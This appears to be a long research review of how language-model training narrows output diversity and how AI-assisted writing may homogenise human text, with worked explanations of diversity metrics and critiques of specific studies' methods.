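
Selecting synthetic text can make skews in training data worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated repeated training in which a filter kept the synthetic examples closest to a narrow reference. The smallest group in the mixture disappeared or nearly disappeared when the new examples replaced the old data, but only shrank when they were added to the old data. Keeping the old data was a partial remedy in these simulations, which were much simpler than language.

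Some models keep writing stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data, the material used after pretraining. Looking only at what is common on the web would not have revealed this cause.

### Comparing versions of one model

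The best way to separate the effects of each training stage is to test the same model before and after it. *Verbalized Sampling* did this with Tulu 3, an open model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. It measured diversity as 100% minus the average cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt. Diversity fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after preference tuning, so tuning appears to have removed about three-quarters of the variety.

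Some of that loss may be an improvement. Base models often go off topic or don't follow the request, and an embedding-based score counts these answers as different. The drop in the score therefore reflects both fewer good alternatives and fewer mistakes.

Models also differ in which training step reduces variety most. In one study that *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes, instruction tuning preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which some families of models lost most of their variety during instruction tuning. The paper also found that some models are more varied than the text they should match. Narrowing is therefore a common but not inevitable result of training.

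A simple test suggests that tuned models still hold information about proportions they don't normally reproduce. *Verbalized Sampling* asked GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 to name a US state, and compared the answers with how often each state came up in about 900 million English web documents. It measured the gap with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of proportions match. For GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.54 when the model named one state at a time and 0.14 when it listed states with their probabilities. For Claude, it fell from 0.76 to 0.15. The web documents are only a stand-in for the models' training data, which neither company publishes, and naming states is far easier than writing an essay.

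This evidence explains why the output is narrow much better than it explains why the output leans a particular way. Tuning and temperature can explain why a model keeps giving the same answer, but not why that answer is Christmas. That probably owes more to the web text and how it was filtered, though raters, system prompts and synthetic text could all contribute.

The source of the skew is hard to identify in Sarvam-M, the Indian model whose suggestions also led to Westernised writing. Its developers built it on a model from the French company Mistral, so the skew could come from Mistral's data, Mistral's tuning, or what the Indian developers added. Nobody seems to have traced a cultural skew through every stage of one model's development. Tulu 3 would suit part of that work because its intermediate versions are public. Researchers could ask each version about festivals and see at which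 stage Diwali's share of the answers drops.

### Asking for several answers

People who can't retrain a model can instead ask it for several answers and the probability of each, a method that Zhang and colleagues propose and call verbalized sampling. A tuned model that always gives its most typical joke when asked for one may give a typical range of jokes when asked for several, and that range should be closer to what the base model learned.

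The researchers tested this on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diversity scores, averaged across models, were:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| Five answers | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |

Quality fell slightly, by up to about three points out of 100. Asking for five answers, without probabilities, produced about two-thirds of the gain for poems and nearly nine-tenths for jokes. The probabilities seemed to matter more to human judges, who saw little difference between the stories until the request asked for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o gave 94% of them when asked for every answer and 92% when also asked for probabilities.

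The model writes these probabilities as text rather than reading them from its internal numbers, so they may be wrong, but asking for them can still help. When *Verbalized Sampling* had Gemini 2.5 Pro simulate 600 rolls of a die without asking for probabilities, the model rolled a four 297 times and never rolled a one. With verbalized sampling, the results were close to even.

A chatbot user can read five openings and choose one, but an inline assistant usually shows a single suggestion. Its developer could have it generate several in the background and show one at random, though this would take more computing and make users wait longer. If the assistant always showed the most probable one, users would again see only the model's most typical text.

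Even if this worked perfectly, it would only undo the narrowing. In the festival example, Diwali would rise from 2% back to 20%, its share of the filtered text, and Christmas would still come up most often, even for a writer in India. Drawing on other parts of what a model has learned may take a different kind of request. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had models do their intermediate reasoning in several languages, and the combined answers covered a wider range of cultural knowledge and values. This can help only to the extent that the training data included those languages.

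## How homogenisation is defined and measured

Homogenisation is a fall in the differences between texts by different people, so it is a property of a set of texts. For example, an assistant may offer two writers the same five varied openings. Both writers then have more to choose from, but if they pick the same opening, their essays will start alike. According to *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), essays may converge in their claims, themes, examples or phrasing. Convergence in one of these doesn't imply convergence in the others.

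### Quality, predictability and averages

The similarity of a set of texts is separate from their quality, so excellent essays can be nearly identical and poor ones can vary widely. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini revise 1,375 student essays in three ways, and found that the essays improved but became much more alike in some respects. According to *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), people asked to judge how diverse a set of texts is tend to confuse diversity with quality.

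Homogenisation also differs from predictability within one text. A language model could guess most of the words in a weather forecast, a wedding invitation and a parking fine, but the three have little in common. Predictable text isn't necessarily repetitive, either. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), machine-written text was more predictable to a language model than human text, but it contained less repetition for a compression program to remove.

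Homogenisation means that writers come to differ less from each other, which is easily confused with a shift in their average. Suppose five Indian writers score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale where higher numbers mean a more American style. One assistant moves them to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Their average rises from 3 to 6, but the variance is still 2, so the group has not been homogenised. Another assistant does homogenise the group, by moving the original scores to 2.5, 2.75, 3, 3.25 and 3.5. The average is still 3, but the variance falls from 2 to 0.125.

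Whether an assistant homogenises writing can depend on which writers are compared. If the group also includes five Americans who write unaided and score 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the variance of all ten writers is 8.25 before the Indians use an assistant. The assistant that made the Indians' writing more American reduces the variance to 3, because it closes most of the gap between the two countries' average scores. It homogenises the group of ten but not the five Indians, so researchers who report homogenisation need to say which texts they compared.

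In real writing, the average and the spread often change at the same time. Sourati and colleagues found that average scores for writing complexity rose after ChatGPT's release, while their variance fell.

### Average similarity between embeddings

The most common measure is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of texts. For *n* texts with embeddings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

mean similarity = (1 / (*n*(*n* − 1))) × Σ cos(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

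where the sum covers every pair of different texts, in both orders. A higher value means that the texts are more alike. The measure is cheap, works on millions of texts and can recognise similar content in different words.

Cosine similarity between embeddings can't always distinguish homogenisation from a shift of the average. For example, two texts with the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. If an assistant's edits add (1, 1) to both, they become (2, 1) and (1, 2). The distance between them is unchanged, but their similarity rises to 0.8 because they now share a component.

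Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that average similarity also becomes less sensitive as a collection grows more varied. Suppose a large collection is divided equally among several kinds of text. Texts of the same kind are identical, and texts of different kinds have nothing in common. Doubling the number of kinds from two to four lowers the average similarity from about 0.5 to 0.25, but doubling it from 20 to 40 lowers the average only from about 0.05 to 0.025.

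*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of Wikipedia sentences. The collections differed in how many topics they covered, how evenly they covered them, or how different the topics were. Average pairwise distance, the counterpart of average similarity, was worse than several alternatives at ranking the collections by diversity, and the paper advises against using it. The tests used only single sentences, so the results may differ for whole essays.

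### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng's alternative, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different texts in a set. Ten identical essays score 1, and ten essays with nothing in common score 10. To calculate it, researchers put the similarity of every pair into a table, *K*, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by the number of texts. They then find the table's eigenvalues, *λ*₁ to *λ*ₙ, which add up to 1 and show how far the variation is spread over separate directions. The score is

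Vendi = exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ)

with 0 ln 0 counted as 0. For two texts with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2:

| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | about 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | about 1.22 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The score is easy to interpret, and it doubles when the number of completely different kinds of text doubles. In Su and colleagues' tests, it ranked the collections better than average distance did, but graph entropy, a less familiar measure, did better still.

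The Vendi score is only as accurate as the similarity values it is computed from. If an embedding model gives even unrelated texts a similarity of 0.92, two unrelated texts will count as about 1.18 texts instead of 2. The score also ignores quality, so a set of random strings could get a very high score. Friedman and Dieng recommend reporting it alongside a measure of quality.

### Counting words and scoring style

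Other measures work directly on the wording. One adds up the share of **distinct word sequences** for lengths of one to four words:

diversity = Σ (different *k*-word sequences / all *k*-word sequences), for *k* = 1 to 4

The sentences "it depends on money" and "it depends on health" contain eight words in total, five of them distinct, so the share of distinct single words is 5/8. This measure detects stock phrases well, but two essays that make the same argument in different words will look diverse.

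The **compression ratio** is the size of a set of texts, joined into one file, divided by the file's size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repetitive text compresses more, so a higher ratio means less diversity. Some papers, including *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, divide the other way round, so a higher score means more diversity. The ratio is quick to calculate, but it doesn't distinguish phrases that many writers share from phrases that one writer keeps repeating. Researchers can also replace each word with its part of speech before compressing, to look for repeated grammatical patterns. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, that version showed the most differences between human-written and model-written news summaries.

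To study a particular feature of style, researchers can give each text a score *s* and calculate the **variance**:

variance = (1 / *n*) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − average score)²

Sourati and colleagues measured the variance in a complexity score that combined vocabulary measures with the distance between grammatically linked words. A fall in variance means that writers have become more alike on that score, whether or not the average has changed. But texts with the same complexity can still differ in every other way.

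Measured homogenisation depends heavily on which feature of the writing is scored. When Inoshita and colleagues compared the revised essays with the originals, the variance in cohesion fell by 70% to 78%, but the variety of perspectives increased. Instructions to strengthen the argument also made the depth of argument more varied. GPT-5 scored the essays, so these results also depend on how consistently it judged them.

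The **average pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares how often writers use each of a set of features, such as particular words or constructions. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) use it in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, a mathematical study of how shared models might affect style. If *p* and *q* are two writers' proportions and *m* is the average of the two, the divergence is

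JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ / *m*ₖ) + ½ Σ *q*ₖ log₂(*q*ₖ / *m*ₖ)

The researcher then averages the divergence over all pairs of writers. Suppose that when introducing a contrast, Asha uses "but" 80% of the time and "however" 20%, while Ben does the opposite. Their divergence is about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an assistant moves Asha to 60% "but" and Ben to 40%, their divergence falls to about 0.03. Thejaswi and colleagues use the measure for linguistic form, not content. It can exaggerate the differences between short texts, which contain too few words to give reliable proportions.

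### How text length misleads

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reanalyses one of Liu's earlier studies, of 6 million Reddit comments. That study had found that conservatives' comments in one political forum became more alike after late 2022, relative to their earlier trend, while liberals' comments in another changed far less. ChatGPT seemed to be the cause because it was released at about that time.

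The apparent rise in similarity was mostly due to the length of the comments. The study used DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare texts, which gives longer comments higher similarity scores. The conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking, so their similarity scores fell and then levelled off. Compared with a trend line that kept falling, the level scores looked like a rise.

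To test this explanation, Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths. Increasing the length from 10 words to 150 raised average similarity by eight times the effect in the original study. They also swapped every comment for a random one of about the same length, which removed any real change in what people wrote. The swapped comments still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When they compared only comments of similar length, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

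Similarity measures can also be misleading when texts get longer. On two technical question-and-answer sites, the same measure showed a clear jump in similarity after ChatGPT's release, but answers had also become longer, and length alone explained the jump.

Measures based on words have a similar problem, because a long text has to reuse common words. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, news articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64 for distinct word sequences, and short human-written summaries of them scored 3.16. The articles' lower score is not evidence that their writers had a poorer vocabulary.

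Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies of homogenisation or diversity, 12 of which compared texts over time. They couldn't confirm that any of these had adjusted its similarity scores for text length. Differences in length are less likely to distort the scores in experiments that randomly assign people an assistant, provided that the assistant doesn't make them write much more or less.

### The choice of embedding model

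Liu and Shu also compared DeBERTa with two models trained to recognise similar sentences:

| Embedding model | Average similarity of random comments | Same comments, cut to between 10 and 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.92 | Rises from 0.904 to 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.52 | Rises from 0.452 to 0.612 |
| mpnet | 0.11 | Stays between 0.125 and 0.151 |

A similarity of 0.6 would therefore be unusually low with DeBERTa and very high with mpnet. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six models' scores with people's ratings of how similar pairs of sentences were. Pairs that scored about 0.8 with one model had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1, while pairs with the same score from another model averaged only 0.19. The models mostly agreed on which pairs were more similar, so the order of the scores was much more reliable than their size.

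A common correction is to subtract the average embedding from every text's embedding, then rescale each result to a length of 1. This removes the component that all the texts share, but it can also reverse a real effect. Liu and Shu applied it to stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which stories written with an AI idea were more alike than unaided ones. After the correction, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike than the unaided ones. Their embeddings had been closer to the overall average, so little remained after the subtraction, and rescaling magnified the small differences that were left.

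### Topics, earlier trends and detectors

People writing about the same thing will produce similar texts with or without AI. Liu and Shu examined the Reddit forums at the time of 30 political events, such as the first Trump impeachment inquiry. Comments became more alike in the week of an event and the week after, then returned to normal by the sixth week. The largest jump in the liberal forum came in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. Researchers who only compared the years before and after ChatGPT could mistake such jumps for an effect of AI.

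An experiment avoids this by giving both groups the same prompt. But if the prompt is very narrow, the unaided texts may already be so similar that an assistant can't make them much more alike.

Some convergence began before ChatGPT's release. Sourati and colleagues found that the complexity of computer science abstracts was already becoming more uniform, though its variance fell nearly three times as steeply after the release. In the conservative Reddit forum, the measured distance between left-leaning and right-leaning users' comments fell by almost 90% between 2019 and 2022, then stopped falling. A study that compared only 2019 with 2024 could attribute this convergence to AI, although nearly all of it had happened by 2022.

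Researchers who study public texts usually don't know which ones involved AI, so they use detection software. Sourati and colleagues used Binoculars, which flags texts that are unusually predictable to a language model. In benchmark tests, it caught more than 95% of AI texts and wrongly flagged less than 1% of human ones. Even with that accuracy, many of the flagged texts can be human-written when AI use is rare. If 2,000 out of 100,000 posts were AI-written, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 1,900 AI posts and 980 human ones, so about a third of the flagged posts would be human-written.

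Binoculars is most likely to wrongly flag human posts that are predictable, so the flagged group could look uniform partly because the detector selected it for predictability. Nobody has systematically tested how well Binoculars handles texts written partly by a person and partly by a model, either. Some of these texts will end up in the "human" group, which could hide a real difference between the groups.

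### Counting pairs as people

In a study of 100 people who each write one essay, an unusual essay affects 99 similarity scores, because it is compared with every other essay. Treating these scores as independent observations makes a result look more certain than it is, as happened in the experiment with Indian and American writers.

A better test treats each writer as a single unit. The researchers can shuffle the labels "assisted" and "unassisted" among the 100 people thousands of times, recalculate the difference in similarity each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the real difference.

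### Do rewrites keep their meaning?

Sourati and colleagues concluded that models mostly keep a text's content when they polish it, while Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that models substantially change what essays mean. Both teams relied partly on embeddings, so their disagreement is a good test of what embedding-based scores can show.

Sourati and colleagues compared each original with its rewrite using text-embedding-ada-002, an older OpenAI model, and 87% of the similarities were above 0.95. However, ada-002 gives almost any two texts a high score. In *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports a score of 0.70 between a sentence about a recession and one about tulips. *Embeddings similarity threshold*, a blog post, reports an average of about 0.85 between the words "apple", "orange", "Facebook", "Jamaica" and "Australia",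 compared with about 0.43 for OpenAI's newer embedding models.

These are informal tests, but *The Chronicles of RAG* (2024), a study of document search, also found that ada-002's scores for matching and non-matching pairs of texts overlapped significantly.

To interpret a similarity score of 0.95, readers need to know how ada-002 scores different texts of the same kind, such as two abstracts about computer vision. If such pairs typically score 0.85, then 0.95 is two-thirds of the way from there to 1, the score for identical texts. If they typically score 0.93, it is less than a third of the way. Sourati and colleagues reported no such comparison, arguing that each original serves as its own baseline. But the original can't show how much a text normally changes when somebody revises it.

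Four of the paper's authors also rated by hand how similar the information was in 20 pairs of Reddit stories, and the average was 2.97 out of 3. This is more direct evidence than the embeddings, but the sample is tiny. Even if none of the 20 rewrites reversed a claim, as many as 14% of all rewrites could. Stories also contain fewer arguments to reverse than essays do.

Abdulhai and colleagues had a better baseline, because they compared the models' revisions with students' revisions of the same essays. They used two other embedding models, MiniLM and one from Google, and both showed the AI revisions moving further from the first drafts than the students' revisions did.

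This shows that the models changed the essays more than the students did, but not that the extra change was in meaning. Embeddings also reflect style, and the models had made the essays more formal and less personal. The charts may also exaggerate the contrast, because they show only the two directions in which the essays' embeddings vary most. If the models shift nearly every essay the same way, that shift is likely to be one of the two. The team's word-frequency comparison doesn't show a change in meaning either, since a writer can replace half the words in an essay without changing its argument.

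The two sets of results are compatible, because a rewrite could score 0.95 with ada-002 and still move much further from the original than a student's revision would. The clearest evidence that models sometimes change meaning is the examples in which a rewrite reverses a claim, which readers can check directly. Researchers could estimate how often models change meaning by asking people to compare the claims in a large random sample of originals and rewrites, with human revisions mixed in so that the readers don't know which are which.

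Both comparisons also measure how far each text moved from its own original, which isn't homogenisation.

### A sound procedure

Suppose a team wants to know whether an assistant makes cover letters more alike. It could randomly assign 400 people to write with or without the assistant, for the same job and with the same word limit. If the assistant rewrites finished drafts, the control group should revise theirs by hand, because human editing may also make letters more alike. The team should also save the first drafts to check how similar the two groups were to begin with.

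The team would first check how its embedding model scores letters for unrelated jobs. It would then compare letters of similar length and repeat the analysis with another embedding model. Replacing each letter with a random one of the same length, as Liu and Shu did with the Reddit comments, would show how much of any difference comes from length alone.

Content and style need separate measures. For content, people who don't know which texts are AI-assisted could list the claims and examples in each one, and researchers could calculate a Vendi score from how much the lists overlap. For style, researchers could use the compression ratio for parts of speech and the variance of a few scores chosen in advance, such as sentence length and formality. A single embedding model shouldn't be used to measure both, because Su and colleagues found that one built to recognise style couldn't measure diversity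 of meaning.

The team should report both the average and the variance of each style score, and test the differences by shuffling writers rather than pairs. If the letters have become more alike in style but cite as wide a range of experience as before, the team can say that the assistant homogenised their style.

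## What the evidence shows about homogenisation

Experiments show fairly consistently that people who write with the same AI model produce more similar texts. It is less clear whether published writing as a whole has become more uniform since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because researchers can rarely tell who used an assistant, and other things changed over the same period.

### Experiments with writers

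*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) tested two of OpenAI's early models and found that the effect on homogenisation depended on the model. The researchers hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten questions, such as what is the most important thing students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, a base model, and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When working with a model, writers could press the tab key to see five possible continuations.

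GPT-3 and InstructGPT each contributed about a third of the text, but only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The researchers had a language model summarise each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much the lists' wording overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. For essays on the same question, the average overlap was 0.154 when people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. When they grouped similar points, the researchers found 94 distinct points per 100 in the unaided essays, 93 with GPT-3 and 88 with InstructGPT.

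The same people wrote in all three ways, in random order, so differences between writers are unlikely to explain this. Tuning is the most likely cause, though InstructGPT was also a newer model than GPT-3.

In Padmakumar and He's study, the extra similarity came mainly from text that InstructGPT supplied, and the sentences people typed themselves did not become more alike. But in the experiments by Jakesch, Bhat and their colleagues, people took up suggested topics in their own words. The results may differ because Padmakumar and He's writers chose when to ask for help and saw five options at a time, so no single suggestion interrupted them.

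In 2024, Doshi and Hauser reported that people who received plot ideas from a model wrote stories that scored higher for creativity individually but were more similar to each other. Both can happen because a good idea helps each writer, while ideas from one model, prompted in the same way, tend to resemble each other. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extends the experiment with 300 plots from ten AI personas, and concludes that varied personas can reduce this similarity. If so, some of the original effect came from how the researchers prompted the model.

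*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 effects from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as *d* = 0.334, which is small. If one AI-assisted work and one unaided work were picked at random, the AI-assisted work would look more typical of its group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The analysis allowed for the fact that several effects often came from the same study.

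The average covers tasks with different results. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes studies of divergent thinking (such as listing uses for a paperclip), idea generation (such as finding ways to improve public transport), writing and visual art. Homogenisation was strongest in idea generation, and there was no strong evidence that the other three differed from one another. This is a little surprising, because idea generation starts from a well-defined problem, which leaves unaided people less room to differ. But such a problem also has more obvious solutions, and a model will tend to suggest those to everyone.

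In a few of the studies, people who had used AI were then given a new task without it, and their ideas were still more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. Other studies compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and found a small fall in variety. These comparisons are closer to real use than laboratory tasks, but they can't establish that AI caused the fall.

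### Why different models may not cancel out

If homogenisation came only from sharing one model, people could avoid it by using different ones. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this by giving three word-based tests to 102 people and to seven models, each from a different developer. They compared each person's answers with every other person's, and each model's with every other model's. They measured the distance between answers as 1 minus their cosine similarity, so a lower number means more similar answers.

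| Test | Average distance between people | Average distance between models | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List uses for an everyday object | 0.738 | 0.459 | 2.2 |
| Write a chain of associated words | 0.835 | 0.534 | 2.0 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.819 | 0.665 | 1.4 |

These effects are very large, although each model's answers were about as original as a typical person's. Answer length can distort such scores, but it can't explain the result for the ten-word test, where everyone gives the same number of words.

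Choosing unrelated models made almost no difference. On the object test, the average distance was 0.441 for five of Meta's Llama models and 0.445 for models from different developers. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible, and promising $200 for the top score, raised the average to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because all seven received identical instructions, while each person drew on different experiences. Writers who ask for help usually supply a draft or some details of their own, which should make the models' answers more varied.

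In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used questions closer to everyday requests. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations. Among the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers to the same question ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe some iPhone cases, GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

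Answers to unrelated questions scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but some of the gap between that and 0.8 is to be expected. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same question share a subject, whoever wrote them. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the lower figure as only a reference for the scale.

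Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, two to three times as many. The models do repeat themselves, but much less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

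When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither team has a set of human answers to the same request, so we can't tell whether people would mention a river less often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

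Wenger and Kenett did compare AI answers with human ones. They excluded 12 suspected bots and inattentive participants, and found broadly similar variety in answers that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common. But their tests are word games, so the evidence is strongest for a kind of writing that few people use an assistant for.

Models probably resemble each other because developers train them on overlapping web data and use similar designs and tuning, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) argues. Switching to another company's model changes none of that, but changing the request may help more. Asking the 15 models to write as a poet who avoids clichés reduced the share of answers that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers that fitted no single idea. It didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas.

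A team whose members use different models would therefore probably still converge, though perhaps less than a team that shares one. An experiment could measure the difference by giving half of its writers the same model and the other half a mix of models.

### Style before and after ChatGPT

The largest study of style in actual use is a 2026 paper by Sourati and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covers more than 880,000 texts, most of them in three collections that begin in January 2018: 318,490 stories from a creative-writing forum on Reddit, 379,583 local news articles from Patch, a network of community news sites, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers from the preprint site arXiv. For each month, the researchers calculated the variance of their complexity score, which combines measures of vocabulary and sentence structure.

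They asked whether that variance changed as soon as ChatGPT appeared, and whether its trend changed afterwards. They also ran a Granger test, which checks whether the variance can be predicted better from its own history plus the share of AI-written texts in earlier months than from its own history alone.

| | Reddit stories | Patch news | arXiv abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend before ChatGPT | No clear trend | Rising slightly | Falling |
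| Immediate change | Not significant (*p* = 0.10) | Fell (*p* < 0.001) | Not significant (*p* = 0.70) |
| Trend afterwards | Turned downwards (*p* < 0.001) | Turned downwards (*p* = 0.049) | Fell faster (*p* < 0.001) |
| Earlier AI use predicts variance | Yes (*p* = 0.002) | No (*p* = 0.11) | Yes (*p* = 0.036) |

The most consistent result is the change in trend, which appears in all three collections. It is weakest for Patch, whose data end only a year after ChatGPT's release. Patch is also the only collection with an immediate fall, which is hard to attribute to ChatGPT because few local reporters could have been using it within weeks of its release.

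Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards may explain why AI use didn't predict the variance in news. The test may also have been too weak to detect a link, because it included AI use in each of the previous 20 months and so estimated about 40 coefficients from about 50 months of data. The Reddit test estimated as many from about 60 months, so its result is less secure than its *p*-value of 0.002 implies. The test on abstracts estimated only 11 coefficients from 77 months, which makes it the most reliable of the three, although its *p*-value is the higher of the two significant ones.

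The time series show that style became more uniform after ChatGPT's release, but not how much of that change ChatGPT caused. Even a convincing Granger result shows only that one thing came before another and helped to predict it. Style could also have changed because a forum attracted different writers or its moderators started removing different stories. Some of the vocabulary measures also depend on text length, so their variance could fall just because texts became more uniform in length.

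### What rewriting removes

To test the effect of AI directly, Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 of the Reddit stories and 1,000 of the abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, and had three models rewrite them. The table gives the change in the variance of complexity for two of the 12 requests they tried:

| Model and request | Reddit stories | arXiv abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −31% | −22% |
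| GPT-3.5, improve syntax and grammar | −25% | −21% |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −16% (not significant) | −21% |
| Gemini Pro, improve syntax and grammar | −24% | −18% |
| Llama 3 70B, rephrase | −50% | −29% |
| Llama 3 70B, improve syntax and grammar | −24% | +23% (not significant) |

Ten of the 12 changes are statistically significant falls. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 21% to 50%, which leaves out a significant fall of 18% and the two results that were not significant. One of those two, for Llama's grammar edits of abstracts, is an increase that may be real, because the team's range of plausible values for it includes only increases.

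The rewriting must have caused these changes, because each new version began as the original text. But the models rewrote everything, and the authors could not reject any edits. Human editors did not revise the same texts, so the experiment can't show whether an ordinary copyedit would have had a similar effect.

Rewriting also made it harder to work out who had written a text. The team trained classifiers to guess authors' traits from several collections, including speeches in the US Congress, students' essays and Facebook posts, then applied them to rewritten versions of the same texts. The scores below are F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

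| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |

After the texts were rewritten, the classifiers lost about 85% of their advantage over guessing when predicting age, and between a third and a half when predicting the other traits. They also more often mislabelled writers as older, male, Democratic or less empathetic.

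Accuracy can fall even if the authors haven't become more alike. The classifiers learned only from original texts, so they would also make more mistakes if a model made every politician sound 20 years older, which would shift the average without reducing the differences between politicians.

A further analysis avoids this problem by testing whether known links between traits and word choice still hold in the rewritten texts. Some links weakened, such as the tendency of women in Congress to use more negative emotion words than men, where the gap shrank from *d* = 0.25 to 0.09. Others held, such as the correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words, which was 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after.

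However, the paper counts a link as lost when it stops being statistically significant, which can happen when the correlation barely changes. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns went from 0.064 to 0.055, and the paper counted it as weakened. The evidence therefore supports a partial loss of personal cues, but the number of lost links overstates that loss.

### Words that spread

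Many reports of AI's influence on writing focus on particular words. Researchers who examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts found that words such as "delves", "underscores" and "showcasing" became markedly more common after ChatGPT's release, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of 'flowery language' in journal abstracts* (2025).

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for the same thing in news. To find the words that models overuse, Juzek gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the originals. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the originals. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

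Juzek then counted how often the 20 words the model most overused in each language appeared in news from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024. They became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average rise of 15.1%. Comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, fell by 4.5%. The overused words rose by 25.5% in English but fell by about 30% in Persian and Japanese, which is hard to reconcile with a uniform worldwide influence. Juzek couldn't adjust for yearly changes in the mix of news sites, which may explain some of the rises and falls.

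The same habits are spreading on the wider web. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran detection software on 490,000 English pages collected between January 2021 and July 2026. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in early 2026 as in early 2023. Words that AI models favour were more than twice as frequent, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" was nearly three times as frequent, though still rare.

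In July 2026, 10% of the pages in Pew Research Center's sample showed significant signs of AI writing, as did over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The second figure is less certain because, according to Pew, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those pages aren't a random selection. The 10% figure is well below the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026, so the estimates clearly depend on the sample and detector used.

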